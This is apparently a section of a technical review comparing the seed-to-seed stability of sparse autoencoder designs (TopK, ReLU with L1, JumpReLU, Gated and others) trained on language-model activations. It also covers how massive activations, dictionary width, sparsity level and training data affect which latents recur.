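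They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. For a fair comparison with L1, they automatically adjust the L1 coefficient during training until the SAE reaches a chosen L0. This avoids the tuning problem in Song and colleagues' test and the loose match in Choi and colleagues' test.

Of the five SAE designs compared, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best but reconstructed the inputs poorly. The other four were L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matching Pursuit, which selects latents one at a time. Matching Pursuit improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between feature directions, without learning the features themselves.

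Another group ranked the designs differently on the same benchmark. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four designs, none of them an L1 SAE, and reports the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned features.

| | *k* = 20 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Here Matryoshka SAEs rank last at both values of *k*. The two studies use different recovery scores and sparsity levels, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reuses training settings from other synthetic experiments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0 because many of their latents were dead. Any of these differences might change the ranking.

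TopK also recovers features far better than BatchTopK in this table, although the two were usually close in Choi and colleagues' data. All four designs do better at *k* = 100 than at *k* = 20, and the true average is 34. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that setting *k* too low is worse than setting it too high, but two values of *k* are too few to show where recovery peaks.

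## Which is more stable on language-model activations, TopK or ReLU with L1?

At the same L0, ReLU+L1 SAEs are usually more stable than TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Part of this lead comes from ReLU+L1 SAEs reconstructing the activations less accurately, and in one study the lead halves when the two designs explain about the same share of the variance. The main study that ranks TopK higher compares the designs at the settings where each scored highest on stability.

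| Study | Model and layer | Width | Sparsity | Score | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | GPT-2 | 36 times the dimension | similar L0 | shared fraction | ReLU+L1 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | L0 of about 62 | stable fraction | ReLU+L1 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | eight models, middle layers | 4 times the dimension | L0 of about 60 | shared fraction of live latents | ReLU+L1 |
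| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | chosen for stability | PW-MCC | TopK |

Chen and colleagues found that TopK features were the least similar between seeds of the methods they tested, which favors ReLU+L1. In one of Choi and colleagues' language-model settings, TopK was more stable at an L0 near 32, but ReLU+L1 was more stable near 128. This fits the earlier prediction that TopK becomes less stable when *k* is larger than the inputs need.

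### The studies that favour ReLU+L1

The first evidence came from separate papers. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose cite it as one of two studies in which different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose's own TopK SAEs shared far fewer, but they were wider, so width could also explain the difference.

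They therefore trained TopK, ReLU+L1 and Gated SAEs on GPT-2. The ReLU+L1 and Gated SAEs, which both use an L1 penalty, had more feature overlap between seeds than the TopK SAEs, and this was still true when they controlled for sparsity. The paper plots the overlap without stating the percentages, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the gap.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-2. At an L0 of about 62, 81% of the ReLU+L1 latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of other runs. With TopK at *k* = 64, 52% were stable. JumpReLU came between them, with 62% stable at an L0 of 58. Each percentage is out of all 16,384 latents, so ReLU+L1's higher score can't come from excluding dead ones.

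*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has the broadest comparison, with five seeds for each design and every SAE trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. TopK has a *k* of 64, and the L1 penalty is tuned to give a similar L0, between 58 and 63. The table shows the share of live latents with a match in another run.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | ReLU+L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 43% | 75% |
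| Pythia-160M | 49% | 45% | 77% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 62% | 84% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 70% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 60% | 74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 62% | 74% |

ReLU with L1 is more stable than TopK in every model, by 14 to 29 percentage points. BatchTopK is within five points of TopK. In a comparison with slightly different settings, JumpReLU is also within five points of TopK in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B, where it is ten points higher. This mostly fits the prediction that designs without a penalty on coefficient size behave alike, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' results, JumpReLU was ten points more stable than TopK.

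The results for Gated SAEs are less consistent. In the related comparison, they share fewer latents than TopK SAEs in seven of the eight models, but Paulo and Belrose found that they share more. A Gated SAE's L1 penalty does not penalize part of the path that sets the coefficients, so grouping it with ReLU+L1 as "L1 methods" hides a difference that matters for stability.

### The study that favours TopK

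Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on residual-stream activations from 500 million tokens. The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output. For each design, they tried several settings and kept whichever gave the highest PW-MCC across three runs. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, with TopK at about 0.80. Gated SAEs scored almost as high as TopK, while rarely active latents lowered the ReLU+L1 SAE's score.

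They present this as an answer to earlier pessimism about stability. They say overlap between runs can be as low as 30% "for Standard SAEs" (their name for ReLU+L1), citing Paulo and Belrose.

The attribution is wrong. The 30% comes from SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, which the latest version of the paper calls TopK SAEs. The January 2025 version, the one available to Song and colleagues, doesn't name the activation function in its sentence about the Llama SAEs, so the mistake is understandable. But that version also states in its abstract and results that L1-trained SAEs overlap more than TopK SAEs do. The figure therefore doesn't support the idea that TopK fixes an instability specific to ReLU+L1.

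### Why does Song and colleagues' ranking differ?

Neither the choice of language model nor dictionary width explains the reversal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tests Pythia-160M, two layers earlier, and finds ReLU+L1 ahead by 28 points. Its SAEs have only 3,072 latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 latents on 768-dimensional activations, as Song and colleagues did, and ReLU+L1 still led by 29 points.

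Differences in how stability is scored explain some of the apparent contradiction. Song and colleagues list how many matched TopK pairs fell into each range of cosine similarity, and 13,640 of 16,383 were above 0.58. If the average over all pairs is 0.80, the share above 0.7 must be between 48% and 83%. The lower end is close to the 49% for TopK on Pythia-160M in the table above.

The change of score could also affect the ranking, because PW-MCC includes every atom, even dead and nearly dead latents, while the shared fractions in the table above cover only latents that fire. Suppose a ReLU+L1 SAE's active latents matched at an average of 0.90 and its nearly dead ones at a chance level of 0.15. If 14% of its latents were nearly dead, its PW-MCC would fall just below 0.80. TopK would then have the higher score even if ReLU+L1's active latents were more repeatable than TopK's.

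This would also explain why Gerasimov and colleagues get the opposite result at the same width. If 81% of all their ReLU+L1 latents were stable, at most 19% could have been dead. Song and colleagues' ReLU+L1 SAE may have had a larger share of dead latents.

Choosing settings by PW-MCC gives each design its most favourable setting, but it may select a weaker L1 penalty than a search over live latents would. A stronger L1 penalty can make the latents that remain active more repeatable, but it can also make more latents inactive, and their poor matches lower the average score. A TopK SAE's sparsity limit doesn't push coefficients towards zero in the same way.

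The procedure also lets L0 and explained variance differ between designs. Given Choi and colleagues' crossover, if the search picked a small *k* for TopK and a weak penalty for ReLU+L1, it would have compared the designs at settings where TopK is strongest.

Decoder normalisation is a less likely explanation. It could matter during training because it stops an SAE from lowering its L1 penalty by lengthening its atoms. However, ReLU+L1 is more stable than TopK both in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which resets atoms to unit length after every training step, and in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who normalise them after training.

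Nearly dead latents and unmatched settings are the best candidate explanations for the disagreement, though no one has tested them directly. Recomputing PW-MCC for Song and colleagues' SAEs on live latents only, and reporting L0 and explained variance too, would probably settle much of it without training new SAEs.

### Comparing at equal explained variance

At the same L0, a TopK SAE reconstructs activations better than a ReLU+L1 SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison at an L0 of about 62, explained variance was 0.892 for TopK and 0.833 for ReLU+L1. ReLU+L1 could therefore be more stable partly because it represents less of the data, for example by leaving out weak features that are hard to learn consistently.

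A fairer comparison for this purpose uses SAEs that explain about the same variance.

| | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU+L1 | about 62 | 0.833 | 81% |
| ReLU+L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% |

In the middle two rows, which are the closest match, ReLU+L1 is still more stable, but by 14 points instead of 29. It also needs almost three times as many active latents to reach nearly the same explained variance. So a researcher who wants few active latents and good reconstruction would choose TopK, while one who wants to reuse labels across runs would have a reason to choose ReLU+L1.

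The result probably holds beyond this pair of rows. Extending a straight line through the two ReLU+L1 rows to TopK's 0.892 gives an L0 of about 136 and about 68% stable latents, compared with 52% for TopK. This is a long extrapolation from two points, and the real curve could bend.

Matching SAEs on explained variance also biases the comparison, because shrinkage lowers a ReLU+L1 SAE's explained variance even when its atoms are right. To match TopK, the ReLU+L1 SAE therefore has to use a weaker penalty than its dictionary might need. A better way to compare the dictionaries would be to refit the coefficients of both SAEs, as Gao and colleagues did when they measured shrinkage, and then match explained variance.

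### Massive activations and the most important latents

All the scores so far treat every latent equally, but researchers who study how a model works usually look first at the latents that affect its output most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures a latent's importance by setting its coefficient to zero and recording how much worse the model predicts the next token. In the GPT-2 TopK SAEs, only about 3 of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run, whereas about 23 of 50 latents picked at random would.

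The paper traces this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the activation vector at a few token positions, often the first. Early feedforward layers produce them, and attention heads then attend heavily to those tokens. Because the values are so large, most of the variance in a middle layer can lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only 70% in Gemma-2-9B.

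A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 equally well with one aligned atom or several tilted ones, as in the earlier three-dimensional example. In practice, TopK SAEs use many tilted atoms ("tiles" in the paper). Each model has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles have a match in another run.

Ranking latents by removing them one at a time exaggerates the importance of each tile, because the tiles' sideways parts cancel and removing one tile breaks the cancellation. Suppose two atoms reconstruct an input vector of length 1, each tilted 80 degrees away from it in opposite directions. Removing both atoms leaves a squared error of 1. Removing only one leaves a squared error of about 8.3, because nothing cancels the other atom's large sideways part.

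An ablation experiment supports this explanation. For each of the top 50 latents, it removes only the part of the latent's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two of the Pythia models, this does 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

The next table compares the share of the 50 most important latents that have a match in another run.

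| Model | Variance along PC1 | Top 50, TopK | Top 50, ReLU+L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 6% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 60% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 9% | 98% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 9% | 96% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 9% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 82% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 84% | 95% |

In the models that PC1 dominates most, a TopK SAE's most important latents are far less repeatable than its dictionary as a whole, but in the Gemma models they are more repeatable. Llama is in between. Its massive activations occur mainly at the marker that begins each text, so its tiles fire almost only there and take up less of the importance ranking. Repeatability also depends on the layer. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of a TopK SAE's top 50 latents have a match.

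The most extreme figures depend on how the experiment defines importance. Leaving the first token position out of the ranking raises top-50 sharing in the GPT-2 TopK SAEs from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. Replacing a latent's nonzero coefficients with other nonzero values from the same latent, instead of with zero, raises it to 83%. The same replacement gives only 28% in Pythia-1.4B, so the problem remains in some models. Still, the finding that the most important latents are the least repeatable results partly from setting coefficients to zero at positions with massive activations.

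Massive activations also distort explained variance. If PC1 accounts for a share *w* of the variance, then

$$1 - \text{EV} = w\,E_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}},$$

where each *E* is the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained in that part of the activations. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and a large *w* makes the second term small as well. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside PC1.

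The comparison at equal explained variance would mean little if PC1 dominated that score. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would score about 0.97 on GPT-2's middle layer. Gerasimov and colleagues report values between 0.83 and 0.89 one layer later, so PC1 probably had much less weight in their activations or in their way of computing the score.

### Adding an L1 penalty to TopK

ReLU+L1 and TopK differ in both activation function and loss. To separate the two effects, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the TopK rule and adds a penalty of weight β on the sum of the coefficients. The table shows the results for two seeds on Pythia-1.4B. The error is the fraction of variance outside PC1 that the SAE leaves unexplained.

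| β | L0 | Error outside PC1 | Top 50 shared | All live latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.228 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 63 | 0.227 | 94% | 68% |
| 1 | 62 | 0.234 | 98% | 79% |
| 3 | 50 | 0.273 | 100% | 88% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.535 | 98% | 93% |

The result at β = 1 is the strongest evidence that the penalty itself improves stability. The SAE still uses the TopK rule and has nearly the same L0 as before. Its error outside PC1 rises by less than 3%, but the share of all live latents with a match rises by 17 percentage points. That closes most of the gap to the ordinary ReLU+L1 SAE on this model, where 84% of live latents have a match. The result also suggests that the gain doesn't require a poorer reconstruction, at least up to this penalty weight.

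Stability alone is a poor basis for choosing settings. In the last row (β = 10), 93% of live latents have a match, but the SAE fails to explain more than half of the variance outside PC1.

On GPT-2, the penalty has a smaller effect on the dictionary as a whole. A β of 0.3 raises top-50 sharing from 6% to 95%, but raises sharing across the whole dictionary only from 46% to 57%, compared with 75% for ReLU+L1. The largest β tested was 0.3, so a stronger penalty might have closed more of the gap. L0 and reconstruction error hardly change.

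The right penalty weight also depends on the training setup, so copying it from one recipe to another could ruin the SAE. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that limited the size of each gradient step, a β of 0.3 left only 53 live latents and an L0 of 0.05. The SAE had in effect stopped reconstructing anything outside PC1.

With the penalty, the number of GPT-2 latents partly aligned with PC1 rises from 65 to about 1,300 per run, whereas we would expect the tiles to disappear based on the earlier two-dimensional example. The share of these latents with a match in another run also rises, from 3% to 72%, because the runs still tilt their atoms but now do so in similar ways.

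The part of each atom that lies along PC1 accounts for only some of this agreement. Once that part is removed from the matched top-50 atoms, their average cosine similarity is 0.17 without the penalty and 0.83 with it.

Some of the added stability may come from separate runs learning the same mixtures of features with PC1. PC1 is present to some degree in many inputs, so an SAE can lower its total coefficients by adding a little of PC1 to the atoms for other features, much as the diagonal latent in the earlier example combined two features. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

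### Which part of a Gated SAE needs the penalty?

A Gated SAE is a useful test because the scale and bias of its magnitude path can enlarge the coefficients without increasing the L1 penalty.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds a second penalty on the final coefficients of Gated SAEs trained on GPT-2. In two control runs, the penalty's gradient reaches only some of the parameters, while the forward computation stays the same.

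| Weight of the added penalty | Parameters it trains | Top 50 shared | All live latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 11% | 41% |
| 0.1 | all that set the coefficients | 92% | 51% |
| 0.1 | scale and bias of the magnitude path | 89% | 50% |
| 0.1 | shared encoder | 10% | 48% |
| 0.3 | all that set the coefficients | 98% | 55% |

The added penalty raises top-50 sharing from 11% to 98%. L0 rises from 57 to 60 and the error outside PC1 falls from 0.157 to 0.146, so the gain doesn't come from a sparser or less accurate SAE.

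The controls show that for the top 50, nearly all of the gain comes from penalising the scale and bias. Neither of them changes the direction of any atom, so their effect on the atoms must be indirect. When the penalty makes every coefficient smaller, the reconstruction falls short of the input. The decoder can make up some of the shortfall by turning its atoms towards the data, so that each contributes more for the same coefficient.

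Penalising only the shared encoder probably fails because the unpenalised scale can grow to compensate. The SAE can then keep its large coefficients and tiles.

Across the whole dictionary, sharing rises from 41% to 50% when the penalty trains the scale and bias, and to 48% when it trains only the encoder. These gains are similar to each other and much smaller than the gain for the top 50. The experiment therefore identifies what stops the tiling of PC1, but it doesn't explain most of the difference in stability between designs.

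Gated SAEs can also be very sensitive to the weight of their ordinary gate penalty. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the weight from 7 to 8 increased top-50 sharing from 15% to 77%, while sharing across the whole dictionary fell from 61% to 56%. A comparison at a single setting could therefore rank Gated SAEs near the top or near the bottom, depending on the weight chosen.

### Does the gap remain without PC1?

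If massive activations caused the difference between TopK and ReLU+L1, removing PC1 from the training data should eliminate that difference. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes PC1 with a method called bypass. Bypass subtracts the PC1 component from each activation vector, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back to the SAE's output so that the language model still receives it.

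Bypass largely repairs the importance ranking. With TopK, top-50 sharing rises to between 79% and 95% across the eight models. Reconstruction also improves, because a standard TopK SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1-aligned atoms on a massive activation. The error outside PC1 falls by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. A small part of this improvement comes from the extra coefficient bypass uses for PC1.

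The difference between the designs remains when the score covers the whole dictionary.

| Model | TopK with bypass | ReLU+L1 with bypass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 82% |
| Pythia-160M | 46% | 83% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 59% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 61% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 80% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 73% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61% | 75% |

With PC1 removed, ReLU+L1 still leads in every model, by 12 to 38 points, and its lead in GPT-2 and the Pythia models is larger than before. Massive activations therefore explain why TopK's most important latents are so unstable in some models, but not why its dictionaries are less stable overall. As in the earlier examples, the more general reason may be that a penalty on coefficient size gives different losses to dictionaries that have the same loss under TopK.

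For an SAE that is already trained, a simpler repair is to leave PC1-aligned latents out of the importance ranking. This excludes 0.7% to 4% of live latents, and 78% to 96% of the new top 50 then have a match in another run. The new top 50 were also more useful in a test of subject–verb agreement. The test involved changing five latents chosen from the ranking to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". On Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% to 32%. On GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, it reached only 9% and 4%, so latents that are both repeatable and important by this measure can still give poor control over a model's behavior.

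Another option is to start one latent along PC1, which doesn't require changing the loss or the data. On GPT-2, this reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing to 68%. However, the error outside PC1 rose from 0.149 to 0.165, and the number of live latents fell from 2,864 to 2,106. Doubling the dictionary width left the number of tiles at about 64, while halving *k* to 32 reduced it to 35. The number of tiles therefore seems to depend more on how many latents can fire at once than on dictionary width.

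## How do dictionary width, sparsity level and training length change stability?

In TopK SAEs, allowing fewer active latents or training longer raises the share of latents that recur across seeds. Widening the dictionary usually lowers that share, though not at every layer. No setting that researchers have tried makes all latents recur.

### Width and the number of seeds

Paulo and Belrose repeated their two-run experiment on Pythia-160M at several widths. The two runs shared a smaller fraction of their latents as the dictionary got wider. EleutherAI concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale instead of converging on one list of features.

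Training more SAEs of the same width finds matches for only some of the unmatched latents. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Paulo and Belrose fitted curves to the decline in this share as they added seeds. A power law that levels off above zero fitted much better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would never recur, but a curve fitted to eight points is weak evidence about what would happen with a hundred seeds.

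Averages from the 96 runs by Gerasimov and colleagues imply a lower figure, with at most about a fifth of latents missing from eight other runs. But their SAEs were half as wide, and they ignored the encoder when matching latents.

### The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B

Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from SAEs with 131,000 latents, four times as many as in the SAEs behind their 42% figure for Pythia. Llama is also about 50 times larger than the Pythia model, and its SAEs were trained on RedPajama V2 instead of the Pile, so width may not explain the whole gap.

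Paulo and Belrose report a fixed ratio of 36 latents per activation dimension, which would make width grow with the model. But the widths they give work out to about 43 latents per dimension for Pythia and 32 for Llama, so the Llama dictionary is narrower relative to its activations.

Model size alone is an unlikely cause. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where every SAE had four latents per dimension, TopK runs agreed more on Llama-3.1-8B than on Pythia-160M. Isolating the effect of width would require training SAEs of several widths on Llama, using the same text and enough tokens to train the widest.

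### Three widths at nine layers

Gerasimov and colleagues did this for three smaller models, using TopK. Each cell gives the unstable share of latents, then the stable share.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, 7 | 8.0% / 44.7% | 6.6% / 44.0% | 5.1% / 43.2% |
| GPT-2, 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
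| Pythia-160M, 4 | 13.6% / 42.1% | 10.9% / 55.8% | 4.9% / 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 6.4% / 46.1% | 7.7% / 52.7% | 11.4% / 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 7 | 4.2% / 65.3% | 2.7% / 64.7% | 2.1% / 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 1.3% / 56.3% | 1.2% / 54.8% | 2.4% / 48.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

From the narrowest SAE to the widest, the stable share of latents falls at seven of the nine layers and rises at the other two, both of them layer 4. The unstable share rises at five layers and falls at four. At layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, both shares fall because more latents recur in some runs but not in others.

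A wider SAE can have more stable latents even when a smaller share of its latents is stable. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the stable share drops from 68% in the narrow SAE to 51% in the wide one, but the number of stable latents triples, from about 11,200 to 33,400. The wide SAE therefore suits someone who wants as many repeatable latents as possible, although a latent picked at random is more likely to be stable in the narrow one. The count may include near-duplicates, since nearest-neighbour matching lets several latents share a partner.

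The paper doesn't explain the jump at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, from 9.6% to 46.8% unstable. Dead latents could cause it if their directions differ between seeds, but the table doesn't list them. Another possible cause is that wider SAEs had fewer examples for each latent, because the usual training budget was one billion tokens at every width. Training the widest Pythia SAEs for longer would test this.

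Apart from that jump, the choice of layer matters at least as much as width. In GPT-2, at the same width, the share of unstable features falls from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap in Pythia was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last layer.

Differences of a few percentage points in this table may mean little, because what appears to be the same GPT-2 setting gave 9.8% unstable and 52.2% stable features in the main experiment, compared with 8.0% and 44.7% here.

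### Feature splitting

Width can affect stability through feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. A latent for dogs might become separate latents for pets, working dogs and particular breeds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no single width gives the basic units. Gerasimov and colleagues summarise the work as showing that features vary with dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose cite its finding that a "meta SAE", trained on another SAE's atoms, can break latents down into more specific features.

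Splitting could either help or hurt stability. Suppose a concept has four equally common subtypes, each input contains exactly one of them, and any two subtype directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2. The SAE may use one latent per input.

- With one latent, the best atom is the average of the four directions, and every well-trained run should find it.
- With two latents, the SAE has to group the subtypes. One run may put 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while another puts 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both have the same loss, but no atom from one run has a similarity above 0.67 to any atom from the other.
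- With four latents, each subtype gets its own atom, the loss is zero, and runs can agree again.

Disagreement appears when the dictionary widens from one latent to two, then disappears when it widens to four. If concepts divide more finely at some layers than at others, the same increase in width could raise stability at one layer and lower it at another. Latents beyond the fourth would be spare, and spare latents also reduced agreement in Song and colleagues' synthetic tests.

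Splitting often comes with absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on inputs that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words starting with L may not fire on "lion" if "lion" has its own latent. EleutherAI at first suspected that different seeds lead to different cases of absorption. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption isn't the main cause of seed dependence, because fewer active latents and longer training make absorption worse but improve agreement between seeds. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the available test wasn't designed for SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

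### The number of active latents

Gerasimov and colleagues varied sparsity for three designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
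| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU+L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU+L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |

Raising *k* from 32 to 80 more than doubles the unstable share of TopK latents and lowers the stable share by 12 percentage points. Paulo and Belrose's sweep on Pythia also finds that stability falls as *k* rises. Both results fit the earlier prediction that spare active latents give training runs more ways to reconstruct the same activations.

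Song and colleagues warn that *k* can also be too small. In their synthetic test, recovery fell sharply once *k* was below the true number of active features. The GPT-2 sweep has no such drop, possibly because 32 latents are still enough for most tokens, but the reconstruction results are evidence against this explanation. Raising *k* from 32 to 80 removes almost 30% of the remaining error, so the extra latents capture something that the first 32 miss.

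A low *k* may instead improve stability by leaving out weaker features. If the strongest features are also the easiest to learn consistently, an SAE that represents little else will look repeatable. Agreement between seeds doesn't penalise these omissions, but Song and colleagues' test does, because it measured whether the SAE found all the true features. The two results are compatible because a low *k* could give a dictionary that is repeatable but incomplete. Extending the GPT-2 sweep down to 4 or 8 active latents would show whether agreement eventually falls too.

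JumpReLU is much less sensitive to sparsity. Its stable share falls by only two percentage points as L0 triples. At an explained variance of 0.902, 60% of its latents are stable, compared with 50% for TopK. How much stability falls with extra active latents therefore depends on how the SAE selects them.

### Training length

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained their main TopK design on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, reaching 9.8% at one billion tokens, the budget of the main experiment. It then levelled off near 8%, so ten times more data removed only about two percentage points. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap with longer training.

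Longer training can bring each run closer to a low point of the loss, but it can't make runs converge on the same dictionary when several have the same loss. Such ties would produce a plateau above zero, but runs stuck in different local minima could also produce one, and the sweep doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### How much data do repeatable features need?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) study much smaller budgets. They train ReLU+L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on three language models, keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of a stream of 500 million activations. They then match latents from the ReLU+L1 and BatchTopK SAEs to latents from versions trained on the full stream, counting a latent as shared if it passes Paulo and Belrose's test.

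| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU+L1 | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU+L1 | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU+L1 | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |

Good reconstruction needs far less training data than stable features do. Ghosh and colleagues tested reconstruction by putting the reconstructed activations back into the language model and measuring how much of its predictive ability survived, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0 and leaving them alone scores 1. One BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B scored 0.984 after 5 million activations and 0.989 after 500 million. But in the BatchTopK SAE matched for that model, only 1% of the latents were shared after 5 million activations.

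The cutoff matters more here than it did in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison. On Qwen3-8B at 50 million activations, ReLU+L1 leads BatchTopK 30% to 18% at a cutoff of 0.7, but BatchTopK leads 49% to 41% at 0.5. Many BatchTopK latents had moved towards their counterparts, but not close enough to count at 0.7.

These figures don't measure seed dependence, and the runs probably started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs the paper describes, both latents have the same index (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). Runs with independent starting weights would almost never produce these matching indices among thousands of latents.

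Starting both runs from the same weights could also inflate the ReLU+L1 scores, because latents that died early in both runs would stay close to their starting directions and count as shared. The Qwen3-8B results at 5 million activations are consistent with this. At a cutoff of 0.3, 33% of ReLU+L1 latents and 34% of BatchTopK latents are shared. At 0.7, more than half of those ReLU+L1 latents still pass, but the BatchTopK share drops to 1%. BatchTopK training includes an auxiliary loss that keeps updating dead latents, so fewer of them would stay near their starting directions.

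The effect of data is also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues report that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed and used each activation once. Both can't be true with their batch size of 2,048, because 500 million activations fill about 244,000 batches and 5 million fill about 2,400. If the small runs stopped after 2,400 steps, they ended before the 5,000-step phase-in of the sparsity pressure was complete. Low matching would then partly reflect too few updates. The matching tables also have no row for a second run on the full stream, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch more data would remove.

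The paper also tests which activations to keep. Random sampling preserves the mix of the full stream, while farthest-point sampling picks activations that are far from those already chosen. On Gemma-2-2B, farthest-point sampling selects activation vectors that are 29% longer on average at the smallest budget. It gives worse reconstructions, but automatic explanations of the latents score higher in 79% of comparisons. The matching tables don't separate the two methods, so the effect of data selection on repeatability remains open.

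Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data set grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. Their proof assumes that training finds the lowest loss and that every dictionary with the lowest loss has the same features. Under these assumptions, more data removes sampling noise, but the seed experiments cast doubt on the second assumption.

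### Does the sparsity rule change these effects?

Researchers have tested sparsity level and sparsity rule together more than any other combination. In Gerasimov and colleagues' table, each additional active latent between an L0 of about 60 and 90 lowers stability by a similar amount for TopK and ReLU+L1, and by much less for JumpReLU. In one of Choi and colleagues' settings, TopK led only at the lower L0, which suggests a stronger interaction between sparsity level and rule.

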